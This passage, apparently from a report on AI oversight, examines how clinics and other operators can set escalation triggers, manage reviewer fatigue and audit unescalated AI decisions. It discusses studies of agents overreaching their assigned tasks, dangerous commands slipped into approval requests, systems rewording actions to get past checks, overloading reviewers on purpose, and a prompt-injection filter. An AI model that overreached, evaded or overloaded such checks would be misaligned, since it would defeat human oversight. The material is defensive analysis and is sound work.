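*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for AI agents that run commands, edit files and deploy software. The test set has 125 actions, deliberately weighted toward hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Three language models then acted as reviewers and labelled the same actions. One was told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called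 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

Turan assigns a cost to each combination of label and decision.

| Label | Allow automatically | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

By this table, escalating all 125 actions carries a total penalty of 73, less than the penalty for allowing two actions that should have been blocked. The guard, a set of rules backed by a language model that scores risk, was poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones, so the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. But the table assigns no penalty for the reviewer's time when an action does need approval, and it doesn't include fatigue.

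Turan adds fatigue through an assumed formula for the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With $C = 25$, it is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onward. The next table shows the share of dangerous actions that went ahead, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

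| Capacity $C$ | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating 64% to 72% of the actions let less danger through than escalating all of them. However, Turan did not measure anyone's fatigue and says this result follows from the assumed formula. The simulation therefore isn't evidence that reviewers tire in this way, and the percentages don't indicate how much a clinic should escalate.

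The best escalation rates also send the reviewer far more cases than they can handle without tiring. Escalating 64% of 125 actions means 80 reviews, even for a reviewer who starts to tire after ten. In this model, an exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, whereas nobody catches one that the guard allows. Extra reviews do harm only when they tire the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end could not let more dangerous actions through. Ranking cases by risk therefore gives some protection against fatigue, as long as the ranking is good and the urgent cases don't arrive last.

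A similar system counts how many cases the reviewer has already handled and adjusts what it sends. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained it on image classification with simulated reviewers who warm up before they tire. On slides of colon tissue, for example, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 80–90%, rises to 90–100%, and eventually falls to 60–70%. On all four image datasets, the system was more accurate than methods that assume a constant reviewer, whatever share of cases the AI handled alone. But the test reviewers tired along the same kind of curve as the training reviewers and never recovered during a session, so the results don't cover reviewers who recover after a break.

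Turan also points out that fatigue can be exploited deliberately, so a clinic should treat an unexplained surge in escalations as a possible attempt to overload its reviewers.

### How real reviewers cope with volume

The closest human test of Turan's scenario is Anthropic's evaluation of its own product, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding assistant that asked permission before acting. At some point, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that reviewers get worse as they handle more requests.

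But the testers who had seen few requests still approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of those approvals. Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, while these testers were barely reviewing. They had no real project at risk, and a nurse with a patient's life at stake would probably take more care. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so a human reviewer isn't always safer when the danger is obvious from the text.

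In the 10,000-case example, reviewing all 600 disagreements is better than no review only if the nurses catch at least 48% of the conflicts. For reviewing just the stakes-weighted 200, the threshold is 19%. Both figures assume that nurses catch severe and ordinary conflicts equally often and never change a correct default. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, either policy would be worse than no review.

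Longer-term data show a similar drift, though the cause is unclear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of a reviewer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and approving more code with fewer comments was reasonable if the agents' code got better.

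The best evidence against assuming that reviewers get steadily worse as they work comes from breast cancer screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women. Over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the experts' cancer detection rate did not fall. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Unlike participants in most laboratory studies of vigilance, they chose their own pace and breaks. Letting nurses choose theirs is easy and seems worth trying, though reading mammograms is very different from judging whether to tell a relative about an overdose.

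Two other medical studies also found no clear link between workload alone and worse decisions. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) found no significant link between a hospital's hourly workload and the accuracy of radiographers' first comments on X-rays. Accuracy was always below 85% when the department handled more than seven examinations an hour, but the measure also counted missing comments as failures, so busy radiographers may have skipped comments rather than misread images.

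*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automated reminders about their patients' care. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that repeats lowered acceptance. Still, repeats are easy to remove. If the assistant drafts the same message to a caregiver three times, the nurse should see one case.

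The share of reviews that turn up a real problem may matter more than the number of reviews. People miss things more often when those things are rare. In one early experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of images that contained a target was cut from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, this happens mainly because people become more reluctant to report a target, not because they get worse at telling targets from other things. In several of the studies they discuss, the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right.

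The trigger controls how rare real conflicts are in the nurses' queue. In the 10,000-case example, nurses would change the default in 0.8% of the cases they reviewed if they reviewed every message, 10% if they reviewed every disagreement, and 21% if they reviewed only the 200 stakes-weighted cases. If the findings on visual search carry over to written cases, the smallest queue should also get the most careful reviews.

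Reviewers can still approve actions they should reject when the queue is shorter and more relevant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action let through 40% of those seven. In a second group, a model handled eight legitimate actions and asked about the other ten, and people let through 46% of the seven. A third group set standing rules in advance and got about 11 requests each, mostly because they chose "ask me" as the rule. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the results. Many of the actions looked helpful, such as buying travel insurance, and the approval requests didn't remind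 people what they had originally asked for.

The content of a review request may therefore matter as much as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files. Problems with human approval contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A clinic could make the same mistake by showing a nurse only "consent rule: forbidden, model: 0.95". The nurse needs to see the patient's message, the proposed text, the recipient, and the likely consequences of sending or withholding it.

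None of these studies gives a figure for nurses' capacity that a clinic could use, so the clinic has to measure its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also suggests planting proposals that contain a serious error to see whether reviewers notice, with a block that stops those proposals from taking effect. The clinic could plant a few at different times of day and at different queue lengths. If nurses catch fewer of them late in a long queue, the clinic should lower its daily limit. If they catch few even at nine in the morning, it should improve the review screen or the training first.

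### What happens to a case while it waits

Even a well-chosen case may wait for a nurse, and the system has to do something in the meantime. There are four main options.

| While the case waits | When it works | Main danger | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | Delay does little harm | A long queue amounts to a refusal | A reminder about an appointment next week |
| Refuse, and look for another way | A safer route exists | The system rewords the action to get past the check | A relative who asks for test results and can ask the patient instead |
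| Take a reversible or harmless step | Part of the benefit is available without the risk | The step turns out to be neither | Emergency advice to the patient who took the double dose |
| Proceed after a time limit | Delay does more harm than a wrong action | An overloaded team approves by default | A reminder about an appointment tomorrow morning |

Holding a message is often the best choice even if the default action is to send it, because nobody can take back a sent message. The system may therefore act differently for the next hour than it would if nobody ever looked at the case. A content platform faces a different choice. In Lykouris and Weng's model, each post either stays up or comes down when it arrives, and a harmful post does more damage the longer people see it. The platform picks the option with the lower expected harm, and a reviewer may correct it later.

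Refusing an action takes less of the reviewers' time than holding it for review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding assistant that receives each refusal with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. The system stops to ask a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the task. A mistaken refusal usually requires only one retry. In the clinic, the limit on refusals would also make it harder for an assistant to keep rephrasing a forbidden message until one version passes.

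The same coding assistant edits files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can inspect the changes and undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) generalises this by sorting actions by reversibility and potential damage. Fixed rules then block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. Few of the clinic's messages are reversible, so the useful interim steps are the harmless ones, such as sending emergency advice to the patient who took the double dose.

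A time limit is the riskiest option because it takes effect most often when reviewers are overloaded. In the 10,000-case example, if all 600 disagreements went to nurses with time for 200, the other 400 would be settled when the time limit ran out. About 40 of those would be conflicts, including six or seven severe ones, and the log might record them all as sent to human review.

The system cannot send the overdose warning just because a time limit has run out, since HIPAA's exception depends on a professional's judgment. It should instead pass the case to someone else, such as the doctor on call. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long a person takes to acknowledge a case, how long until that person actually has control of it, and what the system did in between. A clinic that timed only the nurse's three-minute review could report excellent figures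 even if the patient's message had sat unread for an hour.

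## Finding out what the trigger misses

The review log also leaves out messages the trigger didn't send to a nurse. Under the stakes-weighted trigger in the 10,000-case example, the log would contain 42 overrides but none of the 18 missed conflicts or 20 shared errors. A trigger that missed ten times as many could produce the same log.

Professional basketball has a milder version of this problem. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examines the reports in which the National Basketball Association grades refereeing in the last two minutes of close games. The reports cover every foul the referees called, but only the non-calls that the league's reviewers consider important. In 223 games they listed 591 correct calls and 170 missed fouls, so the referees caught at most 591 of 761 fouls, or about 78%. If the reports listed only 60% of the missed fouls, the true share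 was 68%, and if they listed 30%, it was 51%. The clinic's log covers no unescalated cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the trigger misses anything.

### A silent run before launch

The clinic can first run the trigger on real messages for a few weeks while staff handle them as before and nobody sees its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, where a model predicted how long each patient would stay. Over six months, the system stored predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

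A silent run lets the clinic estimate its review volume before nurses have to handle it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also recommends using the run to check performance for separate groups of patients. But a silent run can't show how nurses will behave once they receive referrals. There is also no standard procedure for silent runs. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials vary hugely and that some measured things of no clinical use. The clinic should therefore decide in advance what result would stop the launch, such as more reviews than its nurses can do.

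### How many unescalated cases to check

After launch, the clinic can draw unescalated cases at random and have a nurse decide each one. If a share $q$ of these cases is wrong, the chance that $n$ random cases contain no error is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

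Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials that found no side effects, because the drug may still have some. The limit rises with each error found.

| Errors found | Highest plausible rate, 300 cases | Highest plausible rate, 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

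At three minutes a case, the smaller sample takes 15 hours and the larger one 150.

A limit of 1% can still allow many missed errors. The trigger with 42 overrides left 9,800 messages unescalated, and 1% of those is 98 errors, more than twice as many as the nurses caught. The actual number in that example was 38, and a random sample of 300 of the unescalated messages would have about a 31% chance of containing none of them.

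Lawyers who search large document collections face the same difficulty when they estimate "elusion", the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is too wide to help when the rate is 0.4%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that a sample of about this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

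The limit also applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for side effects by age and sex. If only 50 of the 300 sampled messages are in Spanish and none is wrong, the error rate for Spanish messages could still be 6%.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

The clinic can learn more from the same number of audits by checking a larger share of high-stakes cases and cases that fell just short of escalation. Decisions near a cut-off are often wrong. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security survey of add-ons for AI agents, checked 50 add-ons that its classifier had scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and found real vulnerabilities in 22 of them.

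The clinic then has to reweight the results, because the sample no longer represents the messages as a whole. To estimate the total errors in each group, it multiplies the number of errors found by the number of messages in the group, then divides by the number audited. The table shows this calculation for an invented month with 40,000 unescalated messages and 600 audits. High-stakes messages go in the first row even if they were also near the cut-off.

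| Group | Messages | Audited | Errors found | Messages per audit | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 400 | 150 | 3 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Near the cut-off | 2,000 | 150 | 6 | 13.3 | 80 |
| Everything else | 37,600 | 300 | 1 | 125.3 | 125 |
| Total | 40,000 | 600 | 10 | | 213 |

The raw error rate in the sample is 1.7%, but the estimated rate for all unescalated messages is 0.53%. More than half of that estimate comes from one message, the only error the auditors found in the last group. If they had found none there, the estimated total would have been 88 errors, and if they had found two, it would have been 339. The clinic still can't skip this group, because a trigger's most confident mistakes are far from any cut-off.

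*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) used this design to check task labels in a software security benchmark. Two rounds of labelling by the same AI model had agreed on 1,400 tasks. Because both rounds could have made the same mistake, people reviewed 90 of those tasks, oversampling the rarer labels. They found two wrong labels, a raw error rate of 2.2%. Both were in a small group, so reweighting reduced the estimate to 0.85%. They found no errors among the 40 tasks reviewed from the largest group, but its error rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

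When the scores predict errors well, this approach can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested it on about 342,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.44%. Dividing the cases into groups and sampling likely errors more heavily within each gave about as precise an estimate from 500 labels as random sampling would give from 3,000. On a small breast cancer dataset, where the scores predicted errors poorly, sampling by score alone did no better than random sampling.

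A small pilot can show where further audits would help most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a pilot with 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled. Errors among the records the model had not flagged caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the final analysis, though the 90% interval for that estimate was wide, from 58% to 99%. The next audits therefore went to unflagged records.

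### Keeping auditors from seeing the verdicts

An auditor who sees that both modules approved a message may agree because of that. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators labelled biased text on their own, then saw an AI judge's label and reasoning wherever they had disagreed with it. They then accepted many of the judge's labels. This doesn't show whether the judge had corrected their mistakes or only swayed them, and *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating the second round as independent agreement.

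The clinic should show auditors the message and the patient's records but hide the verdicts, the scores and what the system did. The auditor decides what should happen, and the clinic compares that with the default action. The clinic should record whether the modules had disagreed, to separate conflicts the trigger missed from errors the modules shared. Auditing on the same day also gives a nurse a chance to act on an overdose that the trigger missed.

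Blind auditors can still miss errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images contained one, the students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. In a field experiment, 290 users of a labelling platform labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. They also labelled images with known answers, and learned after each of these whether they had been right. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

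A clinic could likewise mix old cases with known outcomes into the audit, about half of them real conflicts, and tell auditors the answer after each one. These cases also show what share of conflicts the auditors catch. If they catch only 60% of the known conflicts, and those are about as hard to spot as the others, the estimate of 213 errors should rise to 355.

### What a layered filter's headline figures left out

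Even a complete set of decisions can mislead if the evaluation doesn't explain how it counted referrals. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a filter they had built to screen requests to AI tools. The filter combines written rules with a model that compares each request with known examples. It then allows the request, blocks it or refers it to a person. In an optional step, a language model reviews some of the referrals.

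The test set had 3,479 harmful requests and 1,521 harmless ones. Without the extra review, the filter referred 68.5% of all requests to people. If referrals and blocks both count as positives, the filter caught 94.77% of harmful requests, and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests it treated as harmful) was 11.70%. If only blocks count, it caught 0.80% of harmful requests, and its false-positive rate was 1.51%. Quoting 94.77% alongside 1.51% would be misleading because the two figures treat referrals differently.

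| Measure | Without the extra review | With the extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Requests referred to people | 68.5% | 38.6% |
| Harmful requests allowed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Harmful requests blocked without a person | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| Harmless requests blocked without a person | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Blocked requests that were harmful | 54.9% | 95.3% |

The two versions have identical accuracy figures if referrals count as positives. But the language model's extra review cut the queue by more than 40% and roughly tripled the share of harmless requests refused with no person involved. The filter's policy never let the model release a referred request, so the review could shorten the queue only by refusing requests. The model judged 90 referred requests not to be malicious, of which 57 were harmless and 33 harmful.

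The individual records also showed that the filter's decision could depend on when a request arrived. It blocked twelve harmful requests near the start of the run but referred identical text later. The records didn't show why, but the filter's code used different thresholds during a warm-up period. The developers had not logged the score the filter used to make its decisions, so nobody could check its thresholds afterwards.

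The test set overstated the filter's performance because the developers had tuned the filter on the same 5,000 records, and about two-thirds of those were texts inserted into a few fixed templates. On 1,255 distinct texts without templates, with referrals counted as positives, the filter caught 85.84% of harmful requests and had a false-positive rate of 21.13%.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned these problems into a ten-item reporting checklist. An evaluation of an escalation trigger also needs audit results, and should report at least the following.

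- The share of cases the system acted on, withheld and referred, with an explanation of how the accuracy figures count referrals.
- The escalation rate and the review volume.
- The error rate among decisions made without a person, separately for each default action.
- The estimated numbers of missed conflicts and shared errors, with the sample size, the sampling method and the upper limit, and separate figures for high-stakes cases.
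- The share of reviews that changed the default action, and how many known errors the reviewers caught.
- The thresholds in force, the data behind them, and whether identical cases get identical treatment.

### Searching the cases that nobody flagged

An audit estimates how many errors the trigger misses but corrects only those in the sample. Reviewers with spare time can also search unflagged cases for errors. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to correct errors before paying benefits.

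The simulation compares three ways to use reviewers. Reviewers can check the cases a statistical model ranks as riskiest, check only the specific problems an AI system flags, or check the flags first and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. The simulation's main assumptions favour the flags.

| | Checking an AI flag | Ordinary check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes per flag | 10 minutes per part of the case, such as earned income |
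| Chance of correcting a real error | 80% | 50% |
| Errors within reach | 80% of those visible in the file | Any error in the part checked |

The simulation also assumes that one flag in five is false. Of the 27 states (counting the District of Columbia) that started at or above the 6% limit, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk-based review brought 25, and the combination brought 26. The ordinary checks found errors that the AI could not flag, such as income an applicant never reported. Where both risk-based and combined review got a state below the limit, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

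No real AI system took part. The cost ratio depends heavily on the assumptions, falling from 7 to 2.8 if ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time. The result for flags alone is even less certain, ranging from 14 to all 27 states depending on which kinds of error the AI can detect. The costs also exclude building the system.

The combination failed only in the District of Columbia, partly because reviewers who had checked a flag didn't search the rest of that case. Letting them search the rest brought all 27 below the limit, though it usually cost more elsewhere. A nurse could similarly deal with a missing consent form without noticing that the phone number belongs to someone else. The clinic should ask the nurse to decide on the whole message, not just the disagreement that triggered the review.

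The simulation was possible because states already audit a random sample of SNAP households every month. Auditors reopen the files, interview the people again and collect new information. At a clinic, someone also has to call the patients in part of the sample, because an auditor who reads only the file will miss a consent withdrawn by telephone, just as the modules do.

### Signs of a badly set trigger

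Random audits take months to detect a small change, so the clinic should also watch its daily figures. A change in any of these figures can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses nearly always uphold the default | The default is usually right | Nurses approve it without much thought | Have other nurses decide some of the same cases blind |
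| Disagreements fall after a model update | The new model makes fewer mistakes | The new model repeats the rule checker's mistakes | Audit the cases on which only the old model disagreed with the rule |
| One group's messages dominate the queue | That group has more real conflicts | The model misreads that group's messages | Compare override rates for similar cases, and audit each group's unescalated messages |

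Suppose nurses override 1% of escalated cases. If blind auditors would override 10% of the same cases, the problem is the nurses' review, which changing the threshold won't fix. If the auditors also override about 1%, the trigger is sending cases that don't need a nurse. The clinic should then compare that 1% with the error rate among unescalated cases. If the rates are similar, the trigger selects cases no better than chance, and a stricter threshold would shorten the queue without improving the selection.

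After a model update, the clinic can run last month's messages through both versions. Suppose daily disagreements fall from 326 to 200. If nurses would uphold the default in nearly all the cases that are no longer flagged, the update has removed false alarms. If they would override the default in one in twenty of those cases, the same rate as before, the new version is missing real conflicts.

Suppose messages in Spanish make up 10% of the total but 40% of the queue. Limiting their share would shorten the queue, but it would also discard real conflicts. If nurses override these messages less often than English ones with the same estimated risk, the clinic should recalibrate the estimate for Spanish messages. The clinic should also check groups that rarely appear in the queue, because the model may be missing their conflicts.

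### When a change calls for new thresholds

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises laboratories to consider retesting a system after its models, prompts, instructions, knowledge sources or permissions change. How much work retesting takes depends on whether the nurses' past decisions still apply.

After changing models, the clinic can run the escalated and audited cases through the new one and count what the trigger would now miss. Every escalated case already has a nurse's decision, and the audited cases represent the rest. The clinic then has to refit its estimate of how likely a nurse is to keep the default. It can keep a threshold derived from the costs of errors and reviews, because those costs haven't changed, but it has to reset one chosen from labelled cases, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.9 from the old one.

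A rule change can make old decisions obsolete. If the clinic starts accepting consent by text, a nurse who withheld an update last month might send it today. The clinic needs new decisions for the messages the rule affects, but it can keep its other decisions.

When the patients change, the old decisions remain valid but may no longer be representative. If the clinic gets more of a familiar kind of message, it can give the old cases of that kind more weight. Reweighting won't help if it opens a children's ward, because the old sample has no messages about a child's right to keep something from a parent. The clinic would need to do a new silent run for those messages, or have a nurse review every one at first.

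These changes also limit how low an error rate the clinic can demonstrate. At 300 random audits a month, the clinic would need ten months to complete the 3,000 required to show an error rate below 0.1%, and a new consent rule in the sixth month would restart the count for every message the rule affects.
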